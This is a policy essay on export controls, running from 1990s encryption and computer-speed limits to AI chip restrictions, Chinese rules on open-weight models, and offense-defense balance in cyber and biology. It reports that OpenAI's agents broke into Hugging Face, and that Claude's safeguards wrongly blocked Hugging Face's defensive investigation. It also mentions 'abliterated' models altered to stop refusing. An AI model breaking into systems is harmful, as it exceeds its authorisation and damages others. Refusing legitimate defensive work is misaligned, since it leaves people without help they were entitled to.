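President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the ordinary dual-use list in November 1996. Firms could then export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the police to recover keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 56 bits gives about 65,000 times as many as 40 bits, but that was still too few to be secure. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. In January 2000 the government let firms export retail encryption of any strength after a technical review, except to a few embargoed countries.

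Export lawyers ask about foreign availability, which is whether buyers abroad can get a comparable product from another supplier. If they can, a control loses the exporter a sale without denying anyone the technology. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Counts like this helped American software firms in Congress, because the firms could argue that the policy was ineffective, not just that it reduced their revenue.

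Publication also undermined the export rules. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP appeared on the internet in 1991 and soon spread abroad. American prosecutors investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. The rules did not cover printed books, so in 1997 PGP's makers published a new version's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

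The controls had an effect for most of a decade. Millions of people outside the United States used browsers with weak keys because firms shipped them those versions, and American intelligence agencies presumably found their traffic easier to read. But the people who most worried those agencies could install PGP. The policy also left a security flaw. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted export-strength keys, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

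The government kept its export control on computers but had to keep changing the speed limit above which it applied. Speed was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a licence to sell any computer above the limit to about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. The limits below applied to civilian buyers in those countries and, from August 2000, to military buyers as well.

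| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The export limit on computer performance rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months. In 1999 the rules still restricted a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, and Apple made an advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks. Computer makers had a strong case for looser limits, since foreign firms could build similar machines from ordinary processors, and a customer could link several permitted computers to match the power of a restricted one.

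*Building on the Basics* (1995), a study of these controls by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, sets out a sensible test. A limit makes sense only if it is above the speed that foreigners can easily get anyway, and only if important military work needs that much speed. The second condition was harder to meet. Nuclear weapon designers had done their early work on computers far slower than a 1990s desktop, so a buyer who wanted only a basic design could get all the speed needed long before the limit reached 190,000. Each increase kept the fastest machines under control but freed others that officials had recently considered dangerous.

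Even so, the licensing system delayed some buyers and gave prosecutors rules to enforce. In 1998 a Russian subsidiary of IBM pleaded guilty to selling computers to a nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence and paid $8.5 million, though the laboratory had already received the machines.

### AI chips, bought, smuggled and rented

The American export rules of January 2025, known as the AI diffusion rule, covered advanced chips worldwide and the most capable closed models. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that a vice president of Nvidia objected that the rule would cover technology already in ordinary gaming PCs. This was the foreign availability argument again, but weaker, because the rule mainly targeted large clusters of data-centre chips that few firms outside Nvidia could supply. The argument was much stronger for models. *The Open-Weight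 Paradox* points out that the rule exempted any weights a developer had published, just as the old rules had exempted printed code.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Its policy on sales to China also changed several times. It stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, and allowed the sales again within months. In December 2025 the president said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers and pay the government 25% of the revenue, which gave the government a financial interest in approving exports of a technology it was controlling.

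Chinese buyers also had two ways around the controls. One was smuggling, though estimates of its scale are very rough. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000.

Chinese companies could also rent computing time on AI chips they could not lawfully buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centres could offer such rentals, became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Export officials had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, since nothing was shipped to the customer.

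On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reversed that position. Under its new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most sales to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, and it formally rescinds the diffusion rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule, because BIS had supported a bill to grant such powers and Congress did not pass it.

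The rule will probably hinder Chinese companies much more in training models than in running them. By a rough calculation, a company staying below the limit with 750 H100s would need one to two years at typical efficiency to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about the amount used to train the largest Chinese models so far. That would be too slow for a company trying to keep up. But the same number of chips could run dozens of copies of Kimi K3, and a company could rent a few hundred in each of several unconnected data centres.

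It is hard to tell how much the chip controls have achieved. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of compute leaves the country about two years behind the United States. Yet Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. The founders have reasons to stress their difficulties, and their firms can make up for some missing hardware with better algorithms and distillation. The controls have probably made Chinese models more expensive to develop and limited how many customers Chinese companies can serve. A commentary in Just Security similarly concludes that such controls can gain time but cannot decide who leads in AI.

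### Who decides whether weights are published?

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Joe Khawam argues that export controls on open-weight models work only at the right chokepoints. Publication is the most obvious one, because afterwards a government has to deal with everyone who has a copy instead of one company.

Foreign suppliers can weaken a control on one country's models. An American order took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, and Lawfare recounts that Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day. GLM-5.2 was weaker, so foreign customers still lost access to the newest capabilities, but anyone whose needs GLM-5.2 met could use it instead.

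In the 1990s foreign encryption came from 35 countries, and no single government could have stopped the supply. Today the best open-weight models come mostly from a handful of Chinese developers, who answer to one government. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), first published in The Wire China, reports that in July 2026 China's commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, with a ban on public release among the options. The article argues that the government's support for open models increasingly conflicts with its concern about security. It also warns that officials lack reliable measures of dangerous capability, so they might clear a dangerous model for release.

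On 16 October China's commerce ministry published draft export controls. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on some measure of performance or use. No Chinese model had reached the training threshold. Four, including Kimi K3, had reached the size threshold, but the draft would not cover weights already public. It would also ban exports of AI for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure.

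These thresholds may become outdated, as the limits on fast computers did. Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), so two trillion may soon be ordinary. A developer could also build a model just under the limit, and ChinaTalk notes that the draft gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The top-ten condition would keep pace with the technology, but it would also release models from control as newer ones overtook them, even if the older ones were just as dangerous as before.

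The ministry says that exports involving open-source AI would qualify for automatic licences, so the draft may mainly produce a register of releases. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift in the government's long-standing support for open-weight models. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks the government is showing that it can shut off the supply, but is not yet doing so. Both readings fit the draft, whose public comment period ended only in mid-November.

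Some developers have already restricted their own models. Bloomberg's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba released its latest flagship without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot say they reduced the offensive cyber skills of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further and may be able to restore those skills, and the developers may have removed little if they wanted to keep the models good at programming. Training costs may also be pushing developers towards closed models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites a prediction from April that Chinese laboratories would not be able to afford to train expensive models and then give them away.

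If Chinese developers stopped publishing their strongest models, American restrictions would become more effective because foreign customers would have fewer alternatives. Developers elsewhere also publish weights, so open models would probably fall further behind closed ones but not disappear.

### Time to prepare

A longer lag is useful only if defenders use it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argued that trying to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely would be ineffective and a threat to freedom. She distinguishes between controlling the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at a given time, and controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Reaching the frontier always takes enormous resources, but the access effect soon puts a fixed capability within reach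 of many more people.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner proposes that governments treat the delay before a dangerous capability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which they know what is coming and can prepare. Her examples for cybersecurity include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models' skills into defensive software and planning for recovery after a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a related argument earlier, for adapting society to AI to complement restrictions on what the models can do.

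Suppose a new closed model can find a large class of software flaws that earlier models missed. Its developer gives defenders early access, and they take two months to find the flaws and publish repairs. Office computers install updates fairly quickly, so half of those still vulnerable are repaired every two months. Hospital scanners and factory controllers are harder to take out of service, so repairing half of those still vulnerable takes a year. An open-weight model with the same skill appears four to seven months after the closed one, the range AISI measured for cyber skills.

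| Share still vulnerable when the open-weight model appears | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Office computers | 50% | 18% |
| Hospital and factory equipment | 89% | 75% |
| Office computers, with two extra months | 25% | 9% |
| Hospital and factory equipment, with two extra months | 79% | 67% |

The two extra months could come from either method that Toner recommends, which are delaying an open release and forecasting the dangerous capability so that work starts sooner. For office computers, the extra time halves the remaining exposure. It makes little difference to hospitals and factories, which would need faster repairs or ways of isolating old equipment from the internet. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3, during which it warned organisations about flaws in their systems, would have reduced the 50% in the first row to about 43%.

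The rate assumed for office computers is close to what happens in practice. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2024 found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of a set of flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that about 8% were still open after a year. The slowest repairs therefore take longer than in the example. Even a low percentage can leave many targets, since 9% of a million computers is 90,000, and attackers can search for the ones nobody has repaired. Publishing a repair also makes unrepaired machines easier to attack, because a skilled person can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

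Toner acknowledges that this strategy may fail. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once. Someone may also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also does not expect the approach to help much if the danger comes from an AI system that escapes human control.

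### Does wide access favour the defender?

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging American policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270 organisations, including OpenAI but not Anthropic. The signatories accept that modified versions of open-weight models are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need comparably capable models because attackers will use advanced AI anyway. They also argue that many independent teams will find more flaws than a few companies can, and that closed models carry their own risk because a failure at one of a few providers could affect everyone who depends on it.

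Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or software that open-weight models make more valuable, but an incident that same month supported part of their argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the main site for sharing AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Claude's closed models to work out what the attackers had done. The models' safeguards wrongly flagged the investigation as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*.

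The case is good evidence that safeguards can fail defenders when they most need help, but weaker evidence that everyone should have the weights. An approved account without those safeguards would have served Hugging Face equally well if the company had arranged it beforehand. A large firm can do that, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software probably won't. Publishing the weights gives those defenders access without anyone having to identify them, but it gives attackers the same access.

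In reply to the letter, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that open-weight models were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier. He sells closed models, so he has an interest too. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models modified to stop them refusing requests. Such models might appeal to investigators who keep getting refusals, and also to criminals.

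In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe ask what happens when the attacker and the defender both invest more. They find that in some conflicts, more investment helps the attacker first and the defender later. In a ground war, for example, a small defending army leaves gaps along the border that invaders can use, but if both armies grow large enough, the defender can cover the whole front.

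Their other example is software. In a simplified version, a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with the same probability. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender has missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number only the attacker finds | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | almost 100% |
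| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Giving attackers and defenders better tools makes software less secure until each side finds half of the flaws, and more secure after that. But defenders have to find nearly all of the flaws before a program becomes safe, because one missed flaw may be enough for an attack. There is reason to welcome wide access if AI will soon find almost every flaw, but several bad years are likely first if today's models have raised the share each side finds from 1% to 10%.

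If a head start lets defenders find 99% of the flaws while attackers can still find only half, the number left to the attacker falls on average from 25 to 0.5. This is the main reason to give new models to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The table also assumes the two sides search independently. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender, provided the defender looks first and users install the repair. However, the number of flaws does not stay at 100, because programmers keep writing new code and AI lets them write more of it.

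### Repairing software and protecting people

The people who own a program can usually fix a flaw once it is found, and they can send the same repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. Defenders lack these advantages in biology. Research into which pathogens could cause a pandemic may help scientists prepare, but it can also show an attacker what to make, and people remain vulnerable until they have a vaccine or some other protection. Garfinkel and Dafoe's later stage, in which the defender has closed almost every gap, may therefore never arrive in biology.

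Vaccines are the closest biological equivalent to a software update. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Regulators did not authorise a COVID-19 vaccine based on large trials until that December, and many countries waited much longer for supplies. International health bodies have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days. If an outbreak began with 100 cases and the total doubled every week, it would reach about two million by day 100. If masks, testing and isolation slowed the doubling to every two weeks, the total would be about 14,000.

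Measures that work before a vaccine exists are at least as important as the vaccine. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, developing drugs that work against many viruses, and screening DNA orders. She doesn't claim expertise in biosecurity and offers the list as a sketch. Most of these measures would also help against natural outbreaks, so governments would benefit from the spending even if there were never an attack.

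Commercial demand pays for much of software defence, since a firm that suffers a break-in bears a large part of the cost and will buy protection. It pays for less of pandemic defence. Hospitals buy the masks they need for ordinary work, but few will pay to store a year's supply for an emergency that may never happen. Most of the benefit would go to other people, so governments have to fund that reserve. Even where buyers do pay, defences tend to reach rich users first, as counter-drone equipment has.

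A biological attacker still has to do the laboratory work, which may give governments longer to prepare than the four to seven months measured for cyber skills, but nobody knows how much longer. Toner judged in 2025 that AI companies could already foresee models able to help novices create known pathogens, so in her view the time to prepare had begun. The laboratory trial of that year's models found no clear benefit to novices, which suggests she may have dated the start too early. Of the measures she listed, a government that began then could have stockpiled masks by now, but researchers have sought a universal flu vaccine for decades without success.
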